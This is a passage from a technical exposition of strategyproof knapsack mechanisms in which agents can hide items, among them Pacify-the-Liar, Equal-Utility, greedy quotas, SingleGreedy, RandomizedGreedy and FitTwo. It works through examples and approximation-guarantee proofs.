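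If agent 1 hides the 5, the 6 is still 57% of the sum, but the joint optimum falls to 6, and the 4.5 is 75% of that. Step 2 therefore applies, so the mechanism packs the 4.5 and agent 1 gets nothing. If agent 1 hides the 6 instead, the mechanism packs the 5 and the 4.5, and agent 1 gets 5 as before.

In this example the compromise is also the optimum, but the two can differ when the honest agents own several items. Suppose agent 1 owns an 8 and a 6, and agent 2 owns a 4 and a 1.5. The optimum is the 6 and the 4, worth 10. If the designer always packed the optimum, agent 1 would gain by hiding the 6, because the best remaining selection is the 8 and the 1.5. Here z₁ is 8 and z₂ is 5.5. Since z₁ is 59% of z₁ + z₂ and z₂ is 55% of the joint optimum, the mechanism looks for a compromise worth more than 8.9. Both selections qualify, and agent 1 prefers the one with the 8. The mechanism packs the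 8 and the 1.5, achieving 9.5 out of 10. Agent 1 now gets the 8 without hiding anything, so it has no reason to hide the 6.

With the threshold at 0.618, a compromise always includes items from both agents. Agent 1's items alone can't reach a value of 1.618 · z₂, because step 1 would have applied if z₁ were that large.

### Where the result applies

Feigenbaum and Johnson's theorem on Pacify-the-Liar and its proof are about hiding items, although the summary table in the longer 2015 version lists the mechanism under "Overstat.", their term for inventing items. The 2017 version lists the result under hiding. It could not hold for inventing, because they also prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has any positive guarantee if even one agent can invent items.

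Feigenbaum and Johnson say their analysis of the mechanism also applies to problems with hidden solutions other than the knapsack, if there is at least one solution that is best for all the other agents and that agent 1 cannot hide. In the knapsack problem, the best set of the honest agents' items is such a solution, because agent 1 owns none of those items.

The designer does not need to know in advance which agent is strategic. Feigenbaum and Johnson suggest asking every agent whether it might hide items. If exactly one says yes, the mechanism treats that one as agent 1. Otherwise it packs nothing. The strategic agent has no reason to pose as honest, because it would get nothing. This works in theory, but it relies on exactly one agent being strategic. If all the agents are honest and say so, the knapsack stays empty.

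### When both agents can hide items

Pacify-the-Liar stops being strategyproof if agent 2 can also hide items, partly because step 2 depends on the joint optimum. Take the knapsack of capacity 1 with items a, b and c, but swap the owners, so that agent 2 has a (value 1) and c (value 0.9) and agent 1 has b (value 0.8). Under honest reports, b is 44% of the sum and a is 59% of the joint optimum. The mechanism goes on to the compromise and packs c and b, which gives agent 2 a value of 0.9. If agent 2 hides c, a becomes the joint optimum, step 2 applies, and agent 2 gets 1. The total falls from 1.7 to 1, which is 59% of the true optimum and below the guarantee.

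Using the sum in step 2 as well would prevent this trick, but it would make the compromise fail. When c is missing, a is only 56% of the sum, so step 2 would no longer apply. The mechanism would then need a selection worth more than 1.618, but the best one available is worth 1.

The compromise has a problem of its own, because it favours agent 1. By hiding an item, agent 2 can remove the selection that agent 1 likes best and so force the mechanism to choose one that suits agent 2 better. This can happen in a knapsack of capacity 10 with four items:

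| Item | Owner | Size | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | agent 1 | 5 | 9 |
| e | agent 1 | 4 | 6.5 |
| f | agent 2 | 6 | 10 |
| g | agent 2 | 5 | 8 |

Agent 1 can fit both of its items, so z₁ is 15.5. Agent 2 can fit only one, so z₂ is 10. z₁ is 60.8% of z₁ + z₂, just short of the threshold. The joint optimum is d and g, worth 17, and z₂ is 59% of it. The compromise must be worth at least about 16.2, which leaves two selections, d and g with 17, and e and f with 16.5. Agent 1 gets 9 from d and g but 6.5 from e and f, so the mechanism packs d and g, and agent 2 gets 8.

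If agent 2 hides g, neither individual optimum changes. The joint optimum is now e and f, and agent 2's 10 is 60.6% of its value, still below the threshold. The mechanism again selects a compromise, but now only e and f qualify, so agent 2 gets 10 instead of 8. Step 2 applies to neither list, whether its benchmark is the joint optimum or the sum, so changing the benchmark would not prevent this manipulation. Letting agent 2 choose the compromise would reverse the problem, since agent 1 could then hide items to remove agent 2's favourite.

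## Giving both agents the same expected value: the two-agent lottery

When both agents can hide items, Feigenbaum and Johnson use a lottery, which they call Equal-Utility, that gives both agents the same expected value. Each agent expects half of the total, so neither can raise its own expectation without raising the other's by the same amount. Equal-Utility guarantees 0.657 of the optimum, while no deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than 0.618.

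Equal-Utility has three steps:

1. Compute the values z₁ and z₂ of the two individual optima.
2. If either value is at least τ · (z₁ + z₂), with τ = 0.657, pack that agent's individual optimum.
3. Otherwise, consider all lotteries over feasible sets that give both agents the same expected value, and use the one with the highest expected total.

The third step is a linear programme, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let T be the collection of all feasible sets, and let p(S) be the probability of packing the set S. With all sums running over the sets in T, the programme is:

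maximise Σ p(S) · v(S)

subject to Σ p(S) · v₁(S) = Σ p(S) · v₂(S), Σ p(S) = 1, and p(S) ≥ 0 for every S.

The programme always has a solution, because packing nothing gives both agents 0. Without a lottery, packing nothing is often the only way to give them the same value, as with the items of size 6, 5 and 4.5.

Equal-Utility uses equality only to give the agents a reason to report truthfully, but equal shares can also be a goal in themselves. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) studies two agents who share a limited capacity and measures how much a fairness constraint reduces total value.

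### The lottery on the example

One can solve small cases with a drawing. Each feasible set is a point, with agent 1's value on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical. A lottery between two sets can give any point on the line segment between them, so all lotteries together fill the convex hull of the points. The programme's solution is the highest point of this region on the diagonal, where both values are equal. That point lies on an edge or at a corner of the region, so the lottery never needs more than two feasible sets.

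With the items of size 6, 5 and 4.5, the test fails for both agents, so the mechanism uses the lottery. The useful points are (6, 0) for the 6, (0, 4.5) for the 4.5, and (5, 4.5) for the 5 and the 4.5 together. Agent 2 can get at most 4.5, so the highest equal expected value is 4.5 for each agent. The lottery achieves this by packing the 5 and the 4.5 with probability 0.9 and the 4.5 alone with probability 0.1. The expected total is 9, about 95% of the optimum of 9.5.

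If agent 1 hides the 5, the individual optima stay the same and the lottery runs again. Now only the 6 or the 4.5 can go in, and the two agents' expected values are equal when the 6 has probability 3/7. Each agent then expects 18/7, or about 2.57, so agent 1 loses almost half of its expected value by hiding the 5. If agent 1 hides the 6 instead, it still expects 4.5.

### Why hiding does not pay

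The fallback test uses the sum of the individual optima, so it meets the previous section's first two conditions for a conditional mechanism. It remains to show that the lottery in the third step is strategyproof.

Suppose agent 1 hides some items. The feasible sets that remain are those that contain none of the hidden items, and their values to both agents are unchanged. Any equal lottery over these sets was therefore already available to the programme before the items were hidden. So hiding items cannot raise the best expected total or agent 1's half of it. The same argument applies to agent 2.

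Feigenbaum and Johnson point out that the programme would be strategyproof even without the fallback test. The test is needed for the approximation guarantee. Suppose agent 1 owns an item worth 100, agent 2 owns an item worth 1, and only one item fits. To give both agents the same expected value, the lottery must pack the valuable item with probability 1/101, so the expected total is about 2 out of a possible 100. With the test, the mechanism packs the item worth 100.

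### Where 0.657 comes from

The fallback achieves at least τ of the optimum, as before. For the lottery, Feigenbaum and Johnson find one equal lottery that is easy to evaluate, and the programme's solution is at least as good.

Let o₁ and o₂ be the values of the two agents' parts of the joint optimum, and suppose that o₁ ≤ o₂. (Otherwise, swap the agents' names.) The joint optimum favours agent 2, so the lottery compensates agent 1 by sometimes packing agent 1's individual optimum instead. If it does so with probability p, then

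agent 1 expects p · z₁ + (1 − p) · o₁, and agent 2 expects (1 − p) · o₂.

These are equal when

p = (o₂ − o₁)/(o₂ − o₁ + z₁).

The total is twice what agent 2 expects, or 2 · o₂ · z₁/(o₂ − o₁ + z₁). Dividing the optimum, o₁ + o₂, by this total gives the loss as a ratio:

(o₁ + o₂) · (o₂ − o₁ + z₁)/(2 · z₁ · o₂).

To find the worst case, hold o₂ and z₁ fixed and vary o₁. The numerator is a downward parabola in o₁ that is zero at −o₂ and at o₂ + z₁, so it peaks halfway between them, at o₁ = z₁/2. In the worst case, then, agent 1's part of the joint optimum is worth half of what agent 1 could have alone. Substituting this value and writing x for o₂/z₁ turns the ratio into

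1/2 + x/2 + 1/(8x).

The value of x lies between 1/2 and 1/(ρ − 1), where ρ = 1/τ is the target approximation ratio. The lower bound holds because the joint optimum is worth at least z₁ and agent 2's part is at least half of it. The upper bound holds because o₂ is at most z₂, and the failed test implies that z₂ is less than τ/(1 − τ) = 1/(ρ − 1) times z₁.

At x = 1/2, the loss ratio is exactly 1, so the lottery loses nothing. From there it rises with x, because the more agent 2 contributes, the more often the lottery has to give up the joint optimum to let agent 1 catch up. The worst case is therefore at the upper end of the range. For the lottery to meet the target as well, we need

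1/2 + 1/(2(ρ − 1)) + (ρ − 1)/8 ≤ ρ.

With y = ρ − 1, multiplying by 8y and collecting terms gives 7y² + 4y − 4 ≥ 0. The smallest positive y that satisfies this is (4√2 − 2)/7, or about 0.522, so ρ = (5 + 4√2)/7, or about 1.522. The guaranteed share is 1/ρ = 4√2 − 5, or about 0.657.

A different threshold would make one branch better and the other worse. With τ = 0.6, the lottery would achieve at least 0.75 of the optimum, but the fallback might achieve only 0.6. With τ = 0.7, the formula for the lottery gives only 0.58.

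### The bound is exact for this mechanism

A cleverer analysis could not raise the figure. Feigenbaum and Johnson give an instance with capacity 1 on which Equal-Utility comes arbitrarily close to 0.657:

- Agent 1 owns an item of size 1 and value 1.
- Agent 1 also owns an item of size 1/2 and value 1/2.
- Agent 2 owns an item of size 1/2 and a value just under 1.914.

Agent 2's item falls just short of the threshold, so the lottery runs. The joint optimum consists of the two items of size 1/2, which are worth about 2.414 together. Agent 1 gets only 0.5 from it, so the lottery instead packs agent 1's large item with probability 0.586, which gives each agent an expected value of 0.793. The total of 1.586 is 65.7% of the optimum.

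Packing agent 2's item alone would have achieved 79% on this instance. But the same individual optima can arise when each agent owns one item, worth 1 and 1.914, and both items fit. Packing agent 2's item alone would then achieve only 65.7%, while the lottery achieves 68.6%. The fallback and the lottery thus have different worst cases, which the test cannot distinguish because it uses only the individual optima.

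Feigenbaum and Johnson note that this analysis, like that of Pacify-the-Liar, also holds for other problems with hidden solutions, here provided that each agent has a favourite solution that the other cannot hide. This condition can fail in kidney exchange between hospitals, where the solution that treats the most patients from one hospital may need donors whom the other hospital could withhold.

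### Honest only on average

Equal-Utility is strategyproof in expectation but not universally strategyproof. In the example, agent 1 never gets more than 5 by reporting honestly, but has a 3/7 chance of getting 6 by hiding the 5. So no matter how the designer links the random draws for the two lists, some draws reward hiding, and an agent who knew that such a draw was coming would hide the 5.

Agents who do not maximize expected value could also want to hide items. If agent 1 were a research group that could do nothing useful with less than 6 units of funding, it would have no chance of success if it reported honestly and a 43% chance if it hid the 5. The proof that agents have no reason to lie assumes that agent 1 values a 90% chance of receiving 5 as much as receiving 4.5 for certain.

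The mechanism must also sometimes leave usable capacity empty. In one draw out of ten, it packs the 4.5 alone although the 5 would fit beside it. Adding the 5 afterwards would benefit agent 1 and harm nobody, but if the mechanism allowed such additions, the two agents' expected values would no longer be equal, and the proof that the mechanism is strategyproof depends on that equality.

A designer who requires universal strategyproofness can still use lotteries that guarantee 1/2, including one by Cembrano and colleagues that works for any number of agents.

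### Why the lottery is hard to compute

The linear programme has one variable for each feasible set. Ten items can form up to 1,024 sets, and forty items can form more than a trillion. Only two variables need to be positive in the solution, but finding the right two is hard.

Feigenbaum and Johnson prove that the programme is NP-hard by using it to answer a question about the ordinary knapsack problem. The question is whether some items from a given set, each of size at most 1/2, fit together into a space of 1/2 and have a total value of at least k. They give all these items to agent 1, give agent 2 a single item of size 1/2 and value k, and solve the programme for capacity 1. Agent 2's expected value is at most k, and agent 1's must equal it, so the total is at most 2k. The total reaches 2k only if the lottery always packs agent 2's item, which leaves a space of 1/2 for agent 1. Agent 1's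 expected value can then be k only if some set of its items fits into that space and is worth at least k. Solving the programme therefore answers the knapsack question.

This hardness does not rule out fast approximations. The lottery in the proof of the guarantee, which mixes the joint optimum with one individual optimum, requires only ordinary knapsack problems, and good approximate methods for those exist. But a mechanism that used this lottery in place of the programme's solution would reward hiding, even if it solved every knapsack problem exactly. Take a knapsack of capacity 10 with these items:

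| Item | Owner | Size | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | agent 1 | 8 | 9 |
| i | agent 1 | 5 | 5 |
| j | agent 2 | 5 | 5 |
| k | agent 2 | 2 | 2 |

The joint optimum is h and k, worth 9 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Agent 2's individual optimum is j and k, worth 7 to them. The lottery from the proof packs each selection with probability 1/2, so each agent expects 4.5. If agent 1 hides h, the joint optimum becomes i and j, worth 5 to each agent. The lottery then packs i and j with certainty, so agent 1 gains 0.5. The exact programme prevents this because it already selects i and j from the full list, giving each agent 5.

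Approximate solutions can cause larger gains from misreporting near the threshold of the fallback test. Suppose that z₁ is 1.9, z₂ is 1, and no items of the two agents fit together. Agent 1's share of the sum is 65.5%, so an exact mechanism uses the lottery and agent 2 expects 0.655. But if agent 2 honestly reports a long list, the designer's fast method might find a set worth only 0.98, which is 2% below the optimum. Agent 1's share then appears to be 66.0%, so the designer packs agent 1's individual optimum and agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 2 instead reports only the items in its true individual optimum, the short list is easy to solve, the test fails, and agent 2 expects 0.655 again.

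Agent 2 corrects the designer's mistake by hiding items, but this lowers the total from 1.9 to 1.31. Letting agents propose solutions, as Feigenbaum and Johnson suggest, would have the same effect.

Cembrano and colleagues (2026) give a more general repair that turns any β-strategyproof mechanism guaranteeing α, where β now limits gains in expected value, into a strategyproof mechanism guaranteeing α/β. For each agent, the new mechanism calculates the highest expected value the agent could get under the old one by reporting all or part of its list. It then lowers the probabilities of packing that agent's items until the agent's expected value is exactly 1/β of that maximum. A complete list contains every partial list, so an agent maximizes its expected value by reporting all its items.

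If a designer computed the individual optima exactly and solved the programme to within 1%, still with equal shares, agents could gain only about 1% by hiding items. The repair would then yield a strategyproof mechanism with a guarantee of about 0.64. It would not save much time, because the construction compares all the partial lists an agent could submit, and an agent with 20 items has more than a million. The repair also does not help when the fallback test itself is approximate. In the example with z₁ = 1.9, agent 2 goes from 0 to 0.655 by hiding items, a gain that no finite β can bound.

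### More than two agents

With more agents, the programme could require the same expected value for all of them. Each of n agents would then receive 1/n of the total. The proof of honesty would still hold, but the approximation guarantee would fail. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each own an item worth 10, agent 3 owns an item worth 0.1, and any two of the three items fit. The optimum is 20, but agent 3 can never expect more than 0.1, so requiring equal expected values limits the expected total to 0.3. The fallback test does not catch this case, because neither agent 1 nor agent 2 has much more than half of the sum.

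When there are two agents, a failed test means that neither is much weaker than the other, but when there are three, it means only that no single agent dominates. A designer would therefore need a further rule for leaving out weak agents. Feigenbaum and Johnson do not propose one, and their paper leaves the case of many agents who can hide items as an open problem.

### The gap between 0.657 and 0.917

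No randomised strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 0.917, which is far above Equal-Utility's guarantee. Feigenbaum and Johnson ask whether a better lottery for two agents exists, and later work does not seem to have answered the question. Cembrano and colleagues still credit both two-agent figures to Feigenbaum and Johnson in their 2024 table of results, and still cite the ratio of 1.522 for two agents in their 2026 paper.

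A simple combination of known parts does slightly better. It packs the more valuable of the two individual optima with probability 2/3 and uses the equal lottery from the linear programme with probability 1/3. It has no fallback test. Both parts are strategyproof, and the agents' reports do not affect the probabilities, so the combination is strategyproof in expectation.

It guarantees 2/3 of the optimum. To see why, suppose again that o₁ ≤ o₂. The better individual optimum is worth at least o₂, because agent 2 could have that much alone. The equal lottery is worth at least 2 · o₁, because it could always pack agent 1's part of the joint optimum and add agent 2's part just often enough for agent 2 to expect o₁ as well. The expected total is therefore at least

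(2/3) · o₂ + (1/3) · 2 · o₁ = (2/3) · (o₁ + o₂).

On the instance where Equal-Utility achieves only 65.7%, this combination achieves about 75%. It does worse on the items of size 6, 5 and 4.5, with an expected total of 7 against 9 for Equal-Utility. Changing the probabilities would not improve its guarantee. If the agents own one item each, worth 2 and 1, and both fit, the better individual optimum and the best equal lottery are both worth 2, so any mixture of them yields 2 out of a possible 3. The gap for two agents then runs from 0.667 to 0.917.

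## Greedy quotas: guarantees that hold for any number of agents

With n agents, packing the best individual optimum guarantees only 1/n of the optimal value, and offering the leftover space to the other agents does not fix this. Suppose the capacity is 10, agent 1's only item has size 10 and value 1.01, and nine other agents each own an item of size 1 and value 1. The mechanism picks agent 1, whose item fills the knapsack, and gets a value of 1.01 out of a possible 9.

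In 2024, Cembrano, Klimm and Knaack designed two mechanisms whose guarantees do not depend on the number of agents. Both use a strategyproof version of greedy packing. SingleGreedy, which is deterministic, guarantees 1/3, and RandomizedGreedy, a lottery, guarantees 1/2. In 2026, Cembrano and colleagues still gave these as the knapsack results for an arbitrary number of agents.

### Why ordinary greedy packing rewards hiding

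Greedy packing sorts the items by density, from highest to lowest, and packs them in that order until one does not fit. Take a knapsack of capacity 10 and three items:

| Owner | Size | Value | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| agent 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| agent 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The greedy method packs agent 1's small item and agent 2's item. It then stops, because the large item needs 9 units of space and only 7 are left. Agent 1 gets 4. If agent 1 hides the small item, agent 2's item and the large item fill the knapsack exactly, and agent 1 gets 9.

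Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the greedy method ranking items by value per unit of size, while agents care only about value. A small, dense item can therefore block a larger one that the agent would rather have. Sorting by value would not solve this. An agent with items of size 6, 5 and 5, each worth its size, would get only the item of size 6, but could get the other two, worth 10 in total, by hiding it.

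In both cases, an agent's own items interfere with each other. This can be fixed by using the greedy order only to set how much space each agent receives, and then choosing the best use of that space for the agent.

### Turning the greedy solution into quotas

The fractional greedy solution follows the same order, but cuts the first item that does not fit so that it fills the remaining space. Number the items by density, with ties broken by a fixed rule. Items 1 to ℓ go in whole and item ℓ + 1 is the cut item. Let xᵢ be the share of item i that goes in, which is 1 for the whole items and 0 for everything after the cut item. If all the items fit, every share is 1. The solution is worth

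F = v₁ + … + vₗ + xₗ₊₁ · vₗ₊₁.

F is at least as large as v(OPT(E)), because a designer could not do better than F even if every item could be cut. Replacing any part of the greedy filling would swap denser material for less dense material.

An agent's quota is the space its items occupy in the fractional greedy solution, the sum of sᵢ · xᵢ over those items. The quota mechanism gives each agent the most valuable set of its items that fits into its quota. The result is feasible because the quotas together never exceed the capacity.

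In the example, the fractional greedy solution contains the small item, agent 2's item and 7 units of the large item, so agent 1's quota is 9 and agent 2's is 1. The best use of 9 units for agent 1 is the large item alone, so agent 1 now gets 9 without hiding anything. If it hid the small item, its quota would still be 9.

Hiding items never enlarges an agent's quota. An item's share depends only on how much space the items ahead of it need. When agent 1 hides items, the queue ahead of every other agent's items can only get shorter, so the other agents' quotas cannot fall. The quotas add up to the capacity or the total size of the reported items, whichever is smaller, and hiding items cannot increase that sum. Agent 1's quota is the sum minus the other agents' quotas, so it cannot rise. With fewer items to choose from and no more space, agent 1 cannot get a better set. The quota mechanism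 is therefore strategyproof for any number of agents.

Fixed quotas of C/n would also be strategyproof, but an agent whose only item is larger than C/n would get nothing, no matter how valuable that item is.

### What the quotas can lose

The items that the greedy solution packs whole for an agent always fit into that agent's quota, so the agent's best set is worth at least as much as those items. Over all agents, the total value packed by the quota mechanism is at least that of items 1 to ℓ, so it falls short of F by at most the value of the packed part of item ℓ + 1.

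This loss is small when every item is small. Suppose no item takes up more than 5% of the capacity. If the items do not all fit, the whole items fill at least 95% of the knapsack. They are also at least as dense as the cut item, so they are worth at least 95% of F. The mechanism then guarantees 0.95 for any number of agents. Feigenbaum and Johnson make the same calculation for plain greedy packing. This does not conflict with the limit of 0.618, because the proofs of that limit use much larger items.

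A single large item can make the quota mechanism lose almost all of the possible value. Suppose the capacity is 10, agent 1 owns an item of size 0.1 and value 0.2, and agent 2 owns an item of size 10 and value 10. Agent 1's item is denser and goes in first, which leaves agent 2 with a quota of 9.9. Agent 2's item does not fit, so the mechanism packs a value of 0.2 out of a possible 10. As the size and value of agent 1's item shrink together, the share of the possible value that is packed approaches zero, so the quota mechanism alone has no positive guarantee.

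### SingleGreedy: a fallback for the large cut item

In the bad example, almost all of F comes from one agent's items. SingleGreedy tests for this. Let Fₐ be the part of F that comes from agent a's items. If Fₐ ≥ 2/3 · F for some agent a, the mechanism packs that agent's individual optimum. Otherwise it uses the quotas.

The threshold of 2/3 balances the losses in the two branches. With any threshold τ above 1/2, at most one agent can pass the test.

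If agent a passes, its part of F consists of some whole items and perhaps the cut part of item ℓ + 1. The whole items fit into the knapsack together, and so does item ℓ + 1 on its own. The more valuable of these two selections is worth at least half of Fₐ, so agent a's individual optimum is too. The fallback therefore achieves at least τ/2 of F.

If nobody passes, the owner of the cut item holds less than a fraction τ of F, so the included part of item ℓ + 1 is also worth less than a fraction τ of F. The whole items make up the rest, so the quotas yield more than a fraction 1 − τ of F.

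The guarantee is the smaller of τ/2 and 1 − τ. It is 0.3 at τ = 0.6 and 0.25 at τ = 0.75, and it is largest at τ = 2/3, where both expressions equal 1/3.

### Why agents cannot manipulate the test

Since the quotas are strategyproof, the remaining step is to show that no agent can make the test pass for itself or stop it from passing for another agent.

Suppose agent a hides items. As before, the shares of the other agents' items cannot fall, and neither can those agents' parts of F. F cannot rise, because it is the most that anyone could pack if items could be cut, and there are now fewer items to pack. So no other agent's fraction of F falls. Agent a's fraction is whatever the others leave, so it cannot rise.

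This benchmark is safe even though the agents can lower it, unlike the joint optimum in the earlier counterexample. There, with capacity 1, agent 1 hid c (size 1/2, value 0.9), and the joint optimum switched to agent 1's a (size 1, value 1) and left out agent 2's b (size 1/2, value 0.8). The fractional greedy solution keeps b whether or not agent 1 hides c. With all three items, it contains c and b, and agent 1 holds 0.9 of the total value of 1.7, or 53%. Without c, it contains b and half of a, and agent 1's share falls to 0.5 of 1.3, or 38%.

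The sum of the individual optima, the benchmark for the two-agent lottery, would also be safe from manipulation, but it would miss the bad cases. Suppose a third agent, who also owns an item of size 10 and value 10, joins the example with the tiny item. Neither large item is then worth half of the sum of 20.2, so the test would fail and the quotas would pack only the tiny item. In the fractional greedy solution, one of the two large items comes first and accounts for 98% of F, so SingleGreedy packs it.

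### RandomizedGreedy: a coin toss instead of a test

To handle the cut item, RandomizedGreedy uses the quotas with probability 1/2 and otherwise packs only the most valuable item overall.

The proof of its guarantee takes one line. The quotas yield at least F minus the value of the cut part, and the most valuable item is worth at least as much as the whole of item ℓ + 1. Together the two outcomes are worth at least

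(F − xₗ₊₁ · vₗ₊₁) + vₗ₊₁ ≥ F ≥ v(OPT(E)),

and the lottery yields half of their sum on average.

The lottery is universally strategyproof, meaning that an agent who knew how the coin would fall would still report everything. Packing the most valuable item gives no agent a reason to hide items, because the item's owner could only replace it with a less valuable one, and the other agents cannot displace it by shortening their own lists. The quotas are also strategyproof, and the reports do not influence the coin.

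This mechanism's guarantee cannot be higher than 1/2, and it does little better than that on some ordinary instances. If a hundred equal items all fit, the quotas pack all of them, but half of the time the mechanism packs just one, so it achieves 50.5% of the optimum on average. Replacing the single item with the best individual optimum, which is never worth less and is also strategyproof, would help on many instances but leave the guarantee at 1/2. In the example with the tiny item and one item of size 10, the quotas yield 0.2 and the best individual optimum yields 10, so the average is 5.1, or 51% of the optimum.

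### Both mechanisms on the running example

In the knapsack of capacity 10 with agent 1's items of size 6 and 5 and agent 2's item of size 4.5, every item has density 1, so the tie-breaking rule determines the order. Suppose larger items come first. The fractional greedy solution then consists of the item of size 6 and four fifths of the item of size 5. Both belong to agent 1, so SingleGreedy packs agent 1's individual optimum, the item of size 6. RandomizedGreedy packs the same item on either outcome of its coin flip, because agent 1 can't fit both of its items in its quota of 10 and the item of size 6 is the most valuable. Both mechanisms achieve 63% of the optimum of 9.5, whereas Equal-Utility achieves 95%.

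If smaller items came first, the greedy solution would contain the items of size 4.5 and 5 and half a unit of the item of size 6. Agent 1 would hold 55% of F, and SingleGreedy would use quotas of 5.5 and 4.5, which are just enough for the optimum. RandomizedGreedy would average 7.75. The guarantees hold under either ordering rule if the designer fixes the rule before seeing the reports.

### Computing the outcome

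Finding the fractional greedy solution requires little more than sorting, but the mechanisms must also solve a knapsack problem for each agent. Solving these problems only approximately could again reward agents for hiding items. To come close to the 1/3 guarantee quickly, Cembrano, Klimm and Knaack's mechanisms would need an approximation method whose result never improves when someone removes an item or reduces the capacity.

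A simple lottery avoids the difficulty. It packs items 1 to ℓ with probability 1/2, packs item ℓ + 1 alone with probability xₗ₊₁/2, and otherwise packs nothing. Each agent's expected value is exactly half of its part of F, so the expected total is F/2 and the guarantee is still 1/2. An agent cannot increase its part of F by hiding items, because doing so never raises the total or lowers the other agents' parts.

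This faster lottery is strategyproof only in expectation. With the items of size 2, 1 and 9 from the start of the section, agent 1 expects (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 if it is honest and 9/2 = 4.5 if it hides the small item. But if agent 1 knew that the draw would select the greedy set, it would hide the small item and get 9 instead of 4.

### The earlier lottery by Chen, Gravin and Lu

Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2011 that some positive guarantee is possible for any number of agents. Their knapsack mechanism runs one of three procedures, chosen with equal probability, each suited to a different kind of instance.

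If one item is very valuable, it is enough to pack the most valuable item, which is what the simplest procedure does.

A second procedure handles instances where one agent owns much of the value. It discards all items larger than half the capacity and computes each agent's fractional greedy solution for a knapsack of half the size. The agent with the most valuable solution wins. The procedure packs所有 the whole items in that solution and includes the cut item with probability equal to the fraction that fitted. Both always fit, because the whole items together need at most half the capacity and so does the cut item. The winner's expected value equals the value of its fractional solution, and hiding items could only lower that value.

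When the value is spread over many agents, the mechanism can estimate what density to expect from a sample. The third procedure keeps only fairly small items and assigns each agent to a test group with probability 1/2. If greedy packing of the test group's items yields a value V, the procedure accepts the other agents' items only if their density is at least V/(2C). It goes through those agents in a fixed order and gives each one its best fractional solution in the remaining space, again packing a cut item with a probability equal to its share. It stops after the first agent with a cut item. Agents in the test group can't gain from lying because they get nothing, and the others can't influence the threshold or the order.

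The mechanism runs quickly and is strategyproof in expectation. Chen and colleagues proved only that its guarantee is some positive constant and did not try to make the constant large. Cembrano, Klimm and Knaack put it at 1/576, or about 0.17%. This is the worst-case bound that the analysis could prove, and the mechanism may do much better on a given instance. With the items of size 6, 5 and 4.5, one procedure packs the 6, another packs the 5 and the third packs nothing, so the average is 3.67, or 39% of the optimum. Still, the fast version of RandomizedGreedy is also strategyproof in expectation, and its guarantee is 288 times as high.

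### How the guarantee depends on the number of agents

A designer who knows the number of agents, n, can choose between SingleGreedy and the best individual optimum. The best known deterministic guarantee is therefore max(1/3, 1/n), which is 1/2 for two agents and 1/3 for three or more. With lotteries, the combination from the previous section guarantees 2/3 for two agents, and RandomizedGreedy guarantees 1/2 for every n.

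| Number of agents | Deterministic: best known | Deterministic: upper limit | Lottery: best known | Lottery: upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| 3 or more | 0.333 | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.917 |

The figure of 0.667 requires only strategyproofness in expectation. For universally strategyproof lotteries, the best known guarantee is 1/2 even with two agents.

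The guarantees are better for two agents because the joint optimum has only two parts. One part must be worth at least half of the total, which gives the deterministic guarantee of 1/2. The lottery for two agents also uses the smaller part, by giving both agents the same expected value. This approach fails with three agents.

The greedy mechanisms do not benefit from having only two agents. SingleGreedy can come close to 1/3 even then, as in this knapsack of capacity 10:

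| Owner | Size | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent 2 | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| agent 1 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| agent 1 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| agent 2 | 4.98 | 4.97 |

The fractional greedy solution consists of agent 2's tiny item, one of agent 1's items and nearly all of the other. Agent 1's items account for 67.1% of the solution's value, just enough to pass the test. But they do not fit together, so agent 1's individual optimum is only 5.01. The joint optimum consists of one of them and both of agent 2's items, worth 14.88, so SingleGreedy achieves only 33.7% of it by packing agent 1's optimum. Packing agent 2's individual optimum would have achieved 9.87, or 66%.

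Adding agents doesn't weaken the greedy mechanisms' guarantees either. All of the mechanisms' loss comes from cutting an item, and the fractional greedy solution cuts at most one item for any number of agents.

Nobody seems to know whether the best achievable guarantee is lower for three agents than for two. It cannot rise with n, because a mechanism for three agents also works for two if the third owns nothing. But no known upper bound falls with n, and Feigenbaum and Johnson leave the question open. A deterministic mechanism that guarantees 0.618 for every n may therefore exist. SingleGreedy guarantees 1/3 for every n, so the best achievable guarantee is never lower than that.

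## When value equals size: a deterministic mechanism that reaches the limit

When every item's value equals its size, a case called unit density, the deterministic strategyproof mechanism FitTwo guarantees 0.618 of the optimum for any number of agents. No other such mechanism can guarantee more, because the upper limit is the same under unit density. The three researchers who designed SingleGreedy and RandomizedGreedy also designed FitTwo.

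### When unit density is a reasonable assumption

Unit density suits a designer who wants to use up a resource and values every unit of it equally. A funding agency may regard all the proposals that pass its review as equally good value for money. Feigenbaum and Johnson mention time on a particle accelerator as another resource that scientists apply for. If an hour of beam time yields about the same scientific value in every experiment, an experiment's value is roughly proportional to the hours it uses. Proportionality is enough, because changing the unit of value doesn't change any share of the optimum.

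The agents must also value each item at its size, so each wants as much money or machine time as it can get. Feigenbaum and Johnson point to a related model, Funding Games, in which agents want to maximise the size of their chosen items.

Another of their examples does not fit the assumption that value equals size. A video-sharing website has limited advertising time and earns a fixed share of the profit from each commercial. Two thirty-second commercials take up the same time but can earn very different amounts.

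Under unit density, the value packed equals the capacity used, so the optimum can't exceed the capacity C, which no agent can influence.

### How FitTwo works

FitTwo builds on the quota mechanism, which fills the knapsack in order of density and cuts the last item to fit. The quota mechanism then lets each agent pack its best items into the space its items took up. When all densities are equal, the designer can choose the order, but neither of the obvious orders works well.

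- With larger items first, a large item can crowd out a better pair, as the 6 does in the running example with agent 1's 6 and 5 and agent 2's 4.5.
- With smaller items first, small items can crowd out a large one. Suppose the capacity is 10, agent 1 owns an item of size 6.1 and agent 2 owns items of size 3.75 and 0.2. Agent 2's items go in first and leave a space of 6.05, so the 6.1 no longer fits. The mechanism packs 3.95 out of a possible 9.85, or 40%.

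FitTwo puts larger items first, but begins by leaving out the items that would crowd out too much. Say that two items clash if they do not fit into the knapsack together. The mechanism has a parameter β between 1/2 and 2/3 and works as follows:

1. If any agent's individual optimum fills at least a share β of the capacity, pack the best individual optimum.
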